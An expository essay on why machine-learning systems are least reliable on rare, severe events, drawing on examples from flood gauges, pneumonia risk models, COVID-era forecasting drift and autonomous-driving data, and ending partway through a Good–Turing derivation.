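# When training data is scarcest exactly where the stakes are highest

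## Learning from examples, averages and tails

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from recorded examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Weather services, banks, hospitals and chatbot makers all depend on it. A system's abilities depend on its training distribution, which is the range of cases it learned from and how often each occurred. Nearly all of those cases are ordinary. Floods, market crashes and reactor accidents are rare or absent in the data, yet they cause much of the harm. Insurers, engineers and statisticians worked on this mismatch long before anyone trained a neural network, and they developed much of the useful theory.

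### Training lowers an average

Training begins with a loss, a number that measures how wrong a single prediction is. In the simplest version a right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 1. Given n examples, each with an input x and a correct answer y, the training procedure searches for the model f with the smallest average loss:

R(f) = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + L(f(x₂), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

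This is called empirical risk minimisation. The average over examples stands in for the true average over all possible cases. As *A Bayesian Perspective of Statistical Machine Learning for Big Data* (2018) explains, nobody can compute the true average because the full distribution is unknown.

Each example has a weight of 1/n. Suppose the record covers a million days, ten of which brought a disaster. Together those ten days have a weight of one in a hundred thousand. A model that never predicts disaster is right on 99.999% of days, and an adjustment that catches all ten disasters at the price of eleven false alarms makes the average loss worse. (Most modern systems train on smoother losses that reward well-judged probabilities, not just right answers. The weights are the same.)

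"Good" in this tradition means a small average loss on test data, and *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (2021) points out that a decision can be optimal on average and still fail in a rare catastrophe. An earlier paper, *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (2016), used face detection as an example. Most image crops are easy to sort into faces and non-faces, but a few are odd. If the odd ones make up 1% of the data, a model with a 1% error rate may misclassify all of them. The paper also argued that the typical images already rule out most bad models, so a fairly small number of odd ones might be enough to rule out the rest.

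Developers normally hold back part of their data as a test set and score the finished model on it. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples. It does little about the shortage of disasters, because the test set comes from the same record. A random fifth of the million days contains two disasters on average, and there is about an 11% chance that it contains none. The model that never predicts disaster scores about 99.999% on the test set too.

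More testing of the same kind helps only slowly. If a system fails on a fraction p of cases, n independent tests will all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, a run of 50,000 tests finds no failures 61% of the time. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) concluded that a failure that random testing misses can account for most of the expected harm if it is catastrophic enough. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behaviour nobody observed during development is likely to become prominent once the public has the model. A behaviour with a probability of one in ten million per answer would almost certainly not appear in 100,000 test questions, but would appear about a hundred times in a billion answers.

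### Counting harm instead of errors

We assume that a missed disaster costs 1,000,000, a false alarm costs 1,000, and a correct warning prevents the damage at no cost. We can then compare the model that never warns with one that catches eight disasters out of ten but raises a thousand false alarms.

| Model | Missed disasters | False alarms | Days right | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 10 | 0 | 99.999% | 10,000,000 |
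| Warns sometimes | 2 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 3,000,000 |

The silent model makes a hundredth as many errors as the second model but does more than three times as much harm. The second model catches eight disasters that the silent model misses, but it raises a thousand false alarms, so it does less harm overall only if a missed disaster does more than 125 times as much harm as a false alarm.

In 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued experimental tornado forecasts for districts of the central and eastern United States and reported that more than 95% were correct. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructed the full table: 28 tornadoes forecast and observed, 72 false alarms, 23 misses, and 2,680 occasions on which Finley forecast no tornado and none came, which makes 96.6% correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert had noticed that forecasting "no tornado" every time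 would have scored 98.2%. Finley's forecasts look much better when errors are weighted by the harm they do. Compared with always forecasting "no tornado", they avoided 28 misses but added 72 false alarms, so they did less harm overall if a miss was more than about 2.6 times as harmful as a false alarm, which it surely was.

The general rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, even when that means acting as if something unlikely will happen. If p is the probability of disaster, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, a warning is worth issuing whenever p exceeds F/(F + M). With the costs above, the threshold is about 0.1%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) observes that standard learning methods in effect use 50%, and that one popular method of the time often cut its decision tree down to a single node that put every case in the common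 class. It recommends training on the data as they are, then applying the costs to the model's estimated probabilities. This is sound advice, but it makes the decision depend entirely on the estimate of p, which in the million-day record is based on only ten cases.

Language models show the same gap between errors and harm. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) graded the answers of 21 openly available models on a severity scale from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident invention). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both erred on 58.6% of questions. But by Wang's fitted slopes, each extra point of severity in the upper part of the scale made errors only about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with about 13 times rarer for Ministral-14B. The exact slopes deserve some caution, because when Wang merged the scale's nine steps into five, the new ranking of the models barely resembled the original. Still,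 an error rate alone counts a wrong date the same as a fabricated court ruling.

### Where expected harm is too weak

The simplest measure of an event's stakes is its expected harm, which is its probability times the harm it would do. A one-in-100,000 daily chance of losing 1,000,000 has an expected harm of 10 a day, the same as a certain loss of 10 every day.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, thought it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence. To keep the two separate, they proposed describing a risk by a curve that gives the probability of exceeding each level of damage. Multiplying each consequence by its probability and adding the results reduces the curve to its mean, which is a fair summary only for someone who will face the risk often enough for losses to average out. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) raised a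 related point about learned systems. Each system handles a finite number of cases in use, so its actual losses can be far above the average it was trained to minimise.

The mean is most misleading when a single loss is irreversible. A gambler who loses everything cannot play the next round, and a species that dies out does not recover. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) call such losses ruin in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* and stress that small chances of ruin add up. A one-in-10,000 risk looks reasonable for a single exposure, but the chance of ruin reaches 63% after 10,000 exposures and exceeds 99% after 50,000.

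Taleb and colleagues go further and treat ruin on a global scale as infinitely bad, so that no finite benefit can outweigh any real chance of it. This is harder to accept, because nearly every large decision is between options that all have some chance of ruin, and treating ruin as infinitely bad gives no way of choosing between them. The argument that repeated exposure makes ruin almost certain also assumes that the risk per exposure does not shrink. If the risk starts at one in ten thousand and halves each time, the total risk never passes two in ten thousand. These objections still leave a more modest but important claim, that for an irreversible loss, the chance of *ever* suffering it matters more than the average loss per exposure.

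### Thin tails and power-law tails

How much rare cases contribute to total harm depends on the tail of the distribution, which holds its rare, extreme values. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* contrasts human heights with the sizes of towns. The tallest man on record was 272 cm, less than five times the height of the shortest, who was 57 cm. The largest place in the United States has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest.

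Heights have a thin tail. On the bell curve that roughly describes them, a value three standard deviations above the mean (the standard deviation being the usual measure of spread) or more turns up about once in 740 cases, and one of six or more about once in a billion. Doubling the deviation makes it more than a million times rarer. With a power-law tail the decline is far gentler. The probability of an event of size x or more is

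P(x) = (x / x_min)^(−a)

where x_min is the size at which the law begins to hold and a is the tail exponent. Events k times larger are k^a times rarer, whatever size one starts from. With a = 2, doubling the size only makes an event four times rarer.

Whether the largest events account for most of the total harm depends on how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. The table is based on the assumption that harm is proportional to size, and each band covers sizes ten times larger than the band below.

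| Tail exponent a | Events ten times larger are rarer by | Harm in each band, compared with the band below | Share of total harm from the largest 1% of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 1.6 times as much | approaches 100% as events accumulate |
| 1.1 | 13 times | 0.8 times as much | 66% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 0.3 times as much | 22% |
| 2 | 100 times | 0.1 times as much | 10% |
| 3 | 1,000 times | 0.01 times as much | 5% |

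When a is below 1, each step up in size brings more total harm than the one before. *Power-laws in economy and finance* describes the same boundary for wealth. Below it, a few people hold a fixed share of all wealth no matter how large the population grows.

Newman's fits give an exponent a of 0.80 for the intensity of wars between 1816 and 1980 (battle deaths relative to population) and 0.83 for solar flares, both below 1. American fortunes, at 1.09, and city populations, at 1.30, are above it. Taken literally, an exponent of 1 or less means that the average is infinite. That cannot be true of wars, since no war can kill more people than there are, so the power law must fail at some size. In practice, the average of past events is a poor guide to the next batch. The typical size of the largest event in a record of n events grows as n^(1/a), so with a = 0.8 a record ten times longer has a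 maximum about 18 times larger. Newman cautions that the quoted errors cover only sampling error, and that some quantities with very wide ranges, such as the sizes of wildfires, do not follow a pure power law. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, tries to estimate such tails from limited records.

When a is small, most of the harm comes from a few events, and a training set of ordinary length may well contain none of them.

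### Rare, record-exceeding and novel events

Suppose a phone app predicts how long a bus ride to work will take. It has learned from 600 rides over three winters, using the time of day, the traffic and the weather. Snow delayed four of those rides, by fifty minutes at worst.

Another morning of similar snow is a *rare event*, one that occurs in the data but not often enough for the app to learn it well. The app has four examples to learn from, and they barely affect the average loss over 600 rides.

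Then a blizzard comes, and the bus is three hours late. This is a *record-exceeding event*, which is an event of a familiar kind that is more severe than anything in the data. Some researchers use the term gray swans, which *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) defines as plausible but unobserved extreme events. Here the app has to extrapolate, which means predicting a case outside the range of its training data. The delay might keep rising with the depth of snow as it did before, or it might jump once the ploughs stop running, and four mild examples are not enough to determine which.

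A drivers' strike is a *novel event*, because the data contain no strike of any severity. Time, traffic and weather may all look normal that morning, so the app predicts the usual 35 minutes even though the bus isn't running.

These labels depend on how someone describes the event. The strike is record-exceeding if described as "a very long wait", but merely rare if described as "a day without service" and the record includes a public holiday when no buses ran. Kaplan and Garrick noted that the scenarios in a risk analysis are categories; "pipe break", for example, covers breaks of every size. In *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, an essay on the safety of industrial plants, Epstein doubts that any general rule can fix the point at which an event counts as being without example, since that point shifts with history and with the events being studied.

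*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) puts part of this into a formula. It adds up the probabilities of all categories with fewer than a chosen number of examples, and a second version weights each category by its consequences. Merging categories can only raise the number of examples in each. Combining snow and strikes under "disruption" shrinks the measured blind spot, even though the app has no more data on strikes than before.

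A broader description of a new event can also be informative. Lloyd's of London wrote the first car insurance by treating the car as a ship that navigated on land, according to an insurance analyst quoted in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022). The same analyst recalled an early estimate, made before any airliners had collided in mid-air, that the chance of such a collision was about 14% a year. This was close to the actual rate of about 18% a year between 1955 and 2015, when eleven collisions each killed more than a hundred people.

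The storm that flooded Dubai in 2024 is harder to classify. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported that it brought twice the highest rainfall in the training data for that region, which makes it record-exceeding. Yet the AI weather models GraphCast and AIFS forecast the rain up to eight days ahead, according to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026). The review relays the explanation that the models had learned from dynamically similar storms in other parts of the world. The storm may therefore have been only rare for a model trained on the whole globe. Researchers still dispute how far models can learn from storms elsewhere, and *Beyond the record* (2026) challenges the broader claim that AI forecasts generally fail beyond historical extremes. A storm elsewhere is a useful example for Dubai only if the same physics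 produces the rain in both places, and we cannot establish that from a single city's rainfall record.

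## Why records thin out as harm grows

We can write the mismatch between data and harm as a short argument:

1. A learned system is most reliable where its training data are dense.
2. Data become sparser as events become more severe.
3. Therefore, a learned system is least reliable where its mistakes do the most harm.

Estimates of how often an event happens are more accurate when there are more recorded cases. With k cases, the typical error is about 1/√k of the true rate, which is 1% with 10,000 cases, 10% with 100 and 50% with four. Under a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5, events ten times larger are about 32 times rarer, so the typical error, as a share of the true rate, is about 5.6 times as large.

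*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* used hospital data in which about 1% of patients died after surgery. The models predicted survivors very well but raised many false alarms. More data would not remove all of these. At that death rate, a model that wrongly flags 5% of survivors will flag about five of them for every patient who dies, however many examples it learned from.

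The conclusion is a tendency, and it fails when something other than the number of examples keeps a system accurate. The claim that data become scarcer as severity increases is better supported, because at least four mechanisms cause the scarcity, though a longer record helps with only some of them.

### Large events are infrequent

An extreme flood usually needs several conditions at once, such as soaked ground, a very wet storm and steep terrain that funnels the water. If three independent conditions each occur in one year out of ten, all three coincide in only one year out of a thousand.

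Hurricane Helene killed more than 200 people in the southeastern United States in September 2024. The French Broad River at Asheville, North Carolina, reached 24.67 feet, according to provisional US Geological Survey figures (USGS, 2024), breaking the record of 23.10 feet set in July 1916. At Newport, Tennessee, the Pigeon River rose more than eight feet above a record that had stood since 1902. A model trained on records from the century before Helene would have had no example of a flood at Asheville even as high as the one in 1916.

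Hydrologists describe floods by their return period, the average time between floods of at least a given size. A 500-year flood has a 0.2% chance of happening in any one year. *Floods of June 2024 in Northwestern Iowa*, a USGS report by Marti and O'Shea (2026), describes a flood rarer than that at one of 33 gauges, each with at least ten years of annual peaks. A ten-year record has a 2% chance of containing a 500-year flood, and even a hundred-year record has only an 18% chance. Combining the gauges helps less than their number suggests, because one storm can raise many rivers at once.

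In *Recurrence Intervals for Peak Stage Along Tennessee Rivers Impacted by Hurricane Helene*, Luffman (2025) calculated return periods for the flooding, from 100 years on the Doe River to more than 2,000 years on the Nolichucky. Nobody has 2,000 years of gauge readings, so the larger figure depends heavily on how the calculation extrapolates from smaller floods.

As with the Dubai storm, records from a wider area can include examples that the local record lacks. *Flooding from Hurricane Helene and associated impacts* (2025) notes that tropical cyclones had flooded the region several times before Helene, including more than once in 2004.

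### Prevention removes its own evidence

People who expect a disaster try to stop it. When they succeed, the record shows a good outcome, and a model trained on such records may underestimate the danger. This distorts the data most where people feared the worst, because they took the most care there.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of the project's programs, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A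 hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home without the care that had lowered their risk.

To decide which patients to send home, the hospital needs to know their risk of dying at home, but its data give the risk in intensive care. Suppose 25% of asthmatic patients would die if sent home and 8% die when treated in intensive care. About 11% of all patients in this data set died, so the model learns that asthmatics have a lower risk of death than average. Data from ten times as many patients would only make the 8% estimate more precise.

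A held-out test set would not reveal the mistake either. Caruana and colleagues used 9,847 patient records for training and 4,352 for testing. Asthmatics in both groups had received the same intensive treatment, so a model would have scored better on the test by ranking them as low-risk.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set, a network ranked a patient who died as higher risk than a survivor 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method. The researchers still decided against using the networks on patients. They knew ways to correct the asthma error, but they could not inspect a network to find similar errors. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk.

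Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate kind of readable model on the old records. It again linked asthma to lower risk, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained the two new patterns as well, but had not confirmed it. A doctor can delete such a term from the model or change it so that it raises the predicted risk. The correction has to come from medical knowledge, because the records contain too few untreated asthmatics and withholding care to create more would be unethical. In other fields, reports of near misses can restore some of the evidence that prevention removes.

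### Instruments fail in the events they should measure

An instrument has to survive an event to record all of it. During Helene, floodwater destroyed the gauge on the Nolichucky River at Embreeville, Tennessee, along with a nearby bridge, according to USGS's *LMG WSC Flood Activities in East Tennessee* (2024). The water was still rising steeply when the readings stopped, so Luffman thinks the highest reading is likely too low. USGS's *LMG WSC Response to post-Helene Flooding in East Tennessee* (2024) reported that at other sites, the flood overtopped or destroyed the simple backup gauges that mark the highest water level.

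On 8 October 2024, USGS estimated that the storm had damaged or submerged 10 to 20 gauges around Asheville and in upstate South Carolina. Gauges that survived had problems too. At dozens of sites, the water rose above the range of the curve that converts its height into a rate of flow. Crews had to work out the flow indirectly for more than 40 gauges.

Statisticians call a measurement censored when they know only that the true value lies beyond some limit. Even a few censored values can greatly distort an average. Suppose flood sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5, and every gauge fails in floods more than ten times the minimum size. Only about 3% of floods are that large, but leaving them out lowers the calculated average size by 29%. Recording each one at the level where the gauge failed still lowers it by 21%.

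Field crews can recover part of what the instruments miss from the marks water leaves on trees and bridge supports. The new record for the Pigeon River at Newport came from such marks. Nearly two years after the storm, the NWDTW (2026) conference programme listed a talk on the significant loss of data around Asheville and the work of reconstructing it. But the marks show only how high the water came, not how fast it rose, which a flood-warning system also needs to learn.

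### Catastrophes that leave no observers

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) extend the idea of a missing record to human extinction. They argue that estimates based on Earth's history understate this risk, because nobody can find a catastrophe in Earth's past that would have prevented humans from existing.

Suppose a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting during some period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have no eruption, and humanity survives one in another 50. Only 50 of the 550 worlds that still have observers, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. If humanity could not survive any eruption, no world with observers would have one in its past, however likely eruptions were.

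Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects to the conclusion drawn from this calculation. The factor of 5.5 describes the past that survivors should expect if they already know the risk is 50%, but real observers know the past and want to estimate the risk. Their survival is evidence of lower risk, because worlds with frequent deadly eruptions seldom last long.

Let P be the probability of an eruption in each period and Q the probability of surviving one. The chance of surviving n periods that include k eruptions is

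C(n, k) × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k eruptions among n periods. The last factor, Q^k, represents the danger to observers, and it does not depend on P. It makes every possible value of P less likely in the same proportion, so the record still points most strongly to k/n, just as it would for tosses of a biased coin. The formula that Ćirković and colleagues give for a series of disasters has the same form.

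For example, if the record shows one eruption in eleven periods, we can compare a risk of 1/11 per period with a risk of 1/2. Surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if the risk is 1/11. Among survivors, a past with exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if the risk is 1/2. Combined, these two ratios favour 1/11 by about 72 to one, the same as for one head in eleven coin tosses.

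*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* reaches a similar conclusion about nuclear war. It uses the self-sampling assumption, under which people reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers who exist. It starts with two equally likely levels of risk, a 99% chance of extinction and a 10% chance. After humanity survives the Cold War, the probability of the higher risk falls to 1.1%.

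The dispute depends on whether our own survival counts as evidence. Someone who takes survival for granted, because no human could have observed the alternative, keeps only the factor of four and concludes that history understates the risk. Thomas replies by imagining a Martian who has studied Earth's history and would have seen humanity die out. The Martian and a human have the same information about volcanoes, so it would be odd for their estimates to differ. Thomas acknowledges that philosophers disagree about the rules for this kind of reasoning.

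Whether we count our survival as ordinary evidence affects estimates of how often catastrophes happen. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, tried to avoid the problem by using the time at which Earth formed. If catastrophes that sterilise planets were frequent, observers would mostly live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed fairly late. According to Thomas, this method puts the average time between such catastrophes at 2.5 billion years or more, while counting survival as ordinary evidence gives at least 4.5 billion years at the same level of confidence.

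Thomas's argument is more convincing, so the broken gauge at Embreeville is better evidence of a distorted record than humanity's survival is. But even with an accurate estimate of how often a catastrophe happens, a learned system would still have no example of one and no record of the conditions that lead up to it.

### Old data can describe a different world

Some records are long and complete but no longer describe the system that produced them. Severe events often change that system, as when governments close businesses, patients stay away from hospitals, or traders react to losses and to one another.

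Electricity companies need accurate forecasts because they can store only a limited amount of power. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) reports that French forecasting models are usually wrong by about 1%. In the first weeks of the lockdown that began in March 2020, their error was about 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand. Obst and colleagues trained their own models on 134,400 half-hours of data from January 2012 to August 2019, none of which fell during a lockdown. The models still had the correct temperature and day of the week, but the usual link between these and electricity use had changed because offices and shops were closed.

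A medical model also got worse. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts whether each of more than five million US veterans will die or enter hospital within 90 days. They found no significant change in its performance between the 2016 and 2018 scores. But the share of patients flagged as high-risk who did die or enter hospital fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores.

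Much of that decline came from a fall in the proportion of all the veterans who died or entered hospital, from 3.8% to 3.0%. If the model had continued to identify the same share of these patients and to raise false alarms at the same rate, this fall alone would have reduced the 18.3% to about 15%. The model could still rank patients by risk, but those it labelled "high-risk" were now less likely to die or enter hospital, so anyone who used the old figures to plan care would have overestimated the need.

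New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* reports that, in a different hospital setting, a model for cancer patients became 30% less likely to identify those who needed a timely conversation about end-of-life care.

A common accuracy score can hide such changes. In the surgical study, *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, some models remained almost as good at ranking patients by risk, but the trade-off between predicting deaths and avoiding false alarms became much worse. The study covered a single hospital with relatively few patients in the first wave, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

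### When a few examples are enough

The strongest objection to the argument is that a few examples can still be informative. An engineer who measures a car's braking distance at 50 km/h can predict, without testing at 100 km/h, that the car will need about four times the distance at that speed, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. Knowledge of the mechanism replaces data, as long as the mechanism stays the same. If the brakes overheat and lose their grip at high speed, the car will need more distance than predicted, and the tests at 50 km/h may not reveal this.

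The French lockdown supports both the argument and this objection. Italy had entered its national lockdown a week earlier, and Obst and colleagues used the change in Italian demand to adjust their French model. They reported satisfactory forecasts from the first day of the French lockdown. By also updating their models as new data arrived, they brought accuracy close to its pre-pandemic level. The old French data was still useful too, because the daily pattern of demand in lockdown came to resemble a Saturday's. Another forecaster, whose work they cite, treated lockdown days as non-working days and did significantly better than the French grid operator.

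Knowledge from outside the record helps in the other cases too. Doctors know that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia, even when asthma appears to lower the risk in the data. Ćirković and colleagues note that astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision with a passing star or black hole from what they know of nearby space, without relying on Earth's history, and for asteroids they consider telescope searches more important than crater counts. Weather researchers test whether models can apply what they learn in one ocean basin to storms in another.

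These examples weaken the claim that reliability depends on the *number* of similar cases. A system needs information that still applies to the severe case, and ordinary cases sometimes provide it, but it is hard to know beforehand when they will. Obst and colleagues justified their use of Italian data partly by showing that demand in France and Italy had changed in similar ways during lockdown, a comparison nobody could have made on the first day of the French lockdown.

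Researchers could test the objection by removing every event above a chosen severity from the training data and measuring how well the model predicts those events. To separate scarcity from severity, they would also need a comparison, such as a second model trained on only a handful of examples of some ordinary kind of event and tested on more events of that kind. If both models do well, few examples were enough and the objection holds. If both do badly, the shortage of examples is probably the cause. If only the model for severe events fails, those events probably work differently, and more ordinary data will not help much. The researchers would have to choose any physical laws or related cases before seeing the results, because a good analogy is easy to find afterwards.

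This test would not work for the asthma model, because the necessary outcomes are missing from both the training data and the test data. Better evidence could come from comparing hospitals that sent different proportions of their asthmatic patients to intensive care, if the patients were equally ill when they arrived.

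## Events that are in the data but too few to learn from

A training set can contain a rare event and still leave a system unprepared for it, as happened with the bus app, which had only four snowy rides among 600. Self-driving cars have the same problem on a larger scale. Test fleets have driven millions of miles, and almost none of that driving was dangerous. Liu and Feng (2024) call this the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, because the events that matter for safety are so infrequent that most of the available data contain very little information about them.

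### How ordinary examples hide rare ones

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. At each step, the training procedure draws a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one. The gradient gives the direction and amount to change each parameter to do better on that example. The procedure then averages the gradients and changes the parameters accordingly.

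The average over a batch is only an estimate of the average over all driving. If one example in a million is safety-critical, a batch of 1,000 contains such an example about once in a thousand steps. At the other steps, the adjustment comes entirely from ordinary driving.

Ordinary examples also add noise. A single parameter might control how hard the car brakes in an emergency. Each ordinary example pushes it up or down by 1 at random, so these pushes cancel out in the long run. Each critical example pushes it up by 1. If one example in 1,000 is critical, the true average push is 0.001. The typical error in an average of n examples is about 1/√n, so it takes about a million examples for the error to shrink to 0.001. If the training procedure sets every ordinary push to zero, about 1,000 examples are enough, and only about one of them is critical.

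Liu and Feng prove a general version of this. Let p be the share of critical examples. They assume that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that the average squared gradient is the same for critical and ordinary examples. Then

variance using all examples ≥ (1/p) × variance using only the critical ones

where the variance is the square of the typical error. At one critical example in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large. Liu and Feng describe this as exponential growth, but that is because they measure rarity by the number of zeros in 1/p. The variance is simply proportional to 1/p.

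Both assumptions are strong. Ordinary driving teaches skills that help in an emergency, such as steering and judging distance. And once a network handles ordinary driving well, ordinary examples should produce small gradients and so less noise. Liu and Feng acknowledge that the second assumption is most plausible early in training, and say that neither has to hold exactly. The theorem explains why raw driving data are inefficient for learning about crashes, but the factor of a million is not a forecast for any particular car.

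The few critical examples also have little in common. In an earlier and longer version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) combine rarity with the "curse of dimensionality", the rapid growth in the number of possible situations as the number of features increases. Ten features of a traffic scene, such as the weather, the light and the type of road, give more than a million combinations if each has four possible values. A thousand recorded crashes would cover fewer than one in a thousand of these. Some dangers also depend on a sequence of errors, which is much rarer than a single error. Misidentifying an object in one video frame may not matter, but misidentifying it in many frames in a row can cause a crash.

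According to Liu and Feng, the most common objects in safety-critical driving data are often more than a million times as frequent as the rarest, while existing methods for unbalanced data can usually handle only ratios below a thousand. The shortage gets worse as cars become safer, because they have fewer dangerous encounters to learn from.

Liu and Feng propose three approaches, which developers can combine. The first is to collect more rare events and concentrate training on them. These should include near misses as well as crashes, so that the system also learns from actions that worked. Liu and Feng trained simulated traffic this way for accelerated driving tests, leaving out the uninformative moments. The second is to build models that generalise and reason better, since people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours. That figure understates the experience people draw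 on, because they have already spent many years around moving objects and other people. The third is to make dangerous situations less frequent, for instance with formal rules that block unsafe manoeuvres or with roadside sensors that detect hidden traffic. Liu and Feng warn that the extra information from sensors also adds delay and complexity, and that many existing methods make a car's decisions worse in dangerous situations.

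### Giving rare examples more weight

A simpler way to concentrate on rare events is to give each example of one more weight. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight before averaging. Developers usually make the weight inversely proportional to how common the example's class is. In the record of a million days with ten disasters, each disaster would get about 100,000 times the weight of an ordinary day, so that the two groups counted equally. Oversampling has a similar effect, because it repeats the rare examples or adds synthetic ones. Undersampling discards some of the common examples instead. But copying the ten disasters 100,000 times adds no information, and any accidental feature they share then counts 100,000 times as much.

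Weighting training examples has a clear effect on a small model. It cannot fit every example, so the weights determine which errors it makes. A large neural network can often fit all of its training examples, which leaves no training errors to trade off.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photos of each, with importance weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but for most ratios the effect disappeared after enough passes through the data. On a typical test photo, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the answer, while models that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The 82% figure was helped by taking a majority vote over nine random starts for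 each weighting. Even so, changing the weights seems to have affected predictions little more than changing the random starting point.

Byrd and Lipton also removed many photos of one animal and tried to compensate with weights. Removing the photos clearly changed the predictions, but the weights did not restore the balance. They therefore suggested undersampling as a possible alternative for large training sets.

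*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theory of why the effect of importance weighting fades, and *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a short argument for linear models. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, continued training moves it towards the position farthest from the nearest examples on either side. Weighting an example by three is the same as including it three times, and extra copies in the same place do not change that position.

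Wang and colleagues concluded that the weights lose their effect because of the loss function, not the size of the network. With cross-entropy, the usual loss, the loss on a correctly classified example shrinks exponentially as the example gets farther from the boundary, so the nearest examples end up dominating whatever their weights. They replaced it with a loss that shrinks more slowly, as a power of the distance. The weights then kept their effect, and test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with reweighted cross-entropy.

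More recent work supports the original finding but shows that weights can help if training stops early. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the test on unbalanced photo data and again found that weights made no difference. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only ten. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it had learned all four by about step 70. In their mathematical model, training with and without weights eventually leads to the same result.

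Training often stops early. Byrd and Lipton noted that developers usually adapt the language model BERT to a new task in three or four passes through the data, but in their experiment the predictions of the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 passes to settle. That the weights lose their effect over long training is therefore a poor reason to give them up when training is short.

Developers can also correct for imbalance by retraining only a network's last layer, which turns its internal features into a decision. In *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) first trained a whole network on unbalanced images, using a loss adjusted for how common each class was. They then kept the other layers unchanged and retrained the last one on batches with equal numbers of images from each class.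 With some classes up to 100 times as common as others, accuracy on the rare classes rose by 5.2 and 5.8 percentage points on two small-image datasets. It rose by 6.9 and 9.8 points on two larger datasets, though one of these lost some overall accuracy.

The features were the same before and after, so the network already contained useful information about the rare classes that its last layer had not used. This also fits the research on weights. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites evidence that weights affect larger models less, and it studies weighting for the last layer alone, which has few enough parameters for the weights to matter.

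### Many rare kinds that are common together

Reweighting requires at least a few examples of each class. Many fields have a long tail of events, made up of a great many kinds that are each very rare but together fairly common. If there are 10,000 kinds of strange traffic situation, each with a one-in-a-million chance on any trip, about 1% of trips will involve one of them. After a million trips, the record will contain about 10,000 such situations, but about 3,700 of the kinds will still not have occurred.

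Word frequencies follow the same pattern, with many words appearing only rarely. Efron and Thisted (1976) reported that Shakespeare used 31,534 different words, 14,376 of them only once. They calculated that he probably knew at least 35,000 more.

The Good–Turing method estimates how often kinds of events missing from a record will turn up, even though nobody can list those kinds. It dates from British codebreaking in the Second World War. Good (1953) published it in *The population frequencies of species* and credited the formula to Alan Turing.

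Let pᵢ be the probability that a case is of kind i. Among n independent cases, the probability of seeing that kind exactly once is

n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n − 1)

because any of the n cases could be the one, and the other n − 1 must all be of other kinds. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen exactly once, which we can call N₁. Dividing by n gives

N₁/n = the sum over all kinds of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n − 1)

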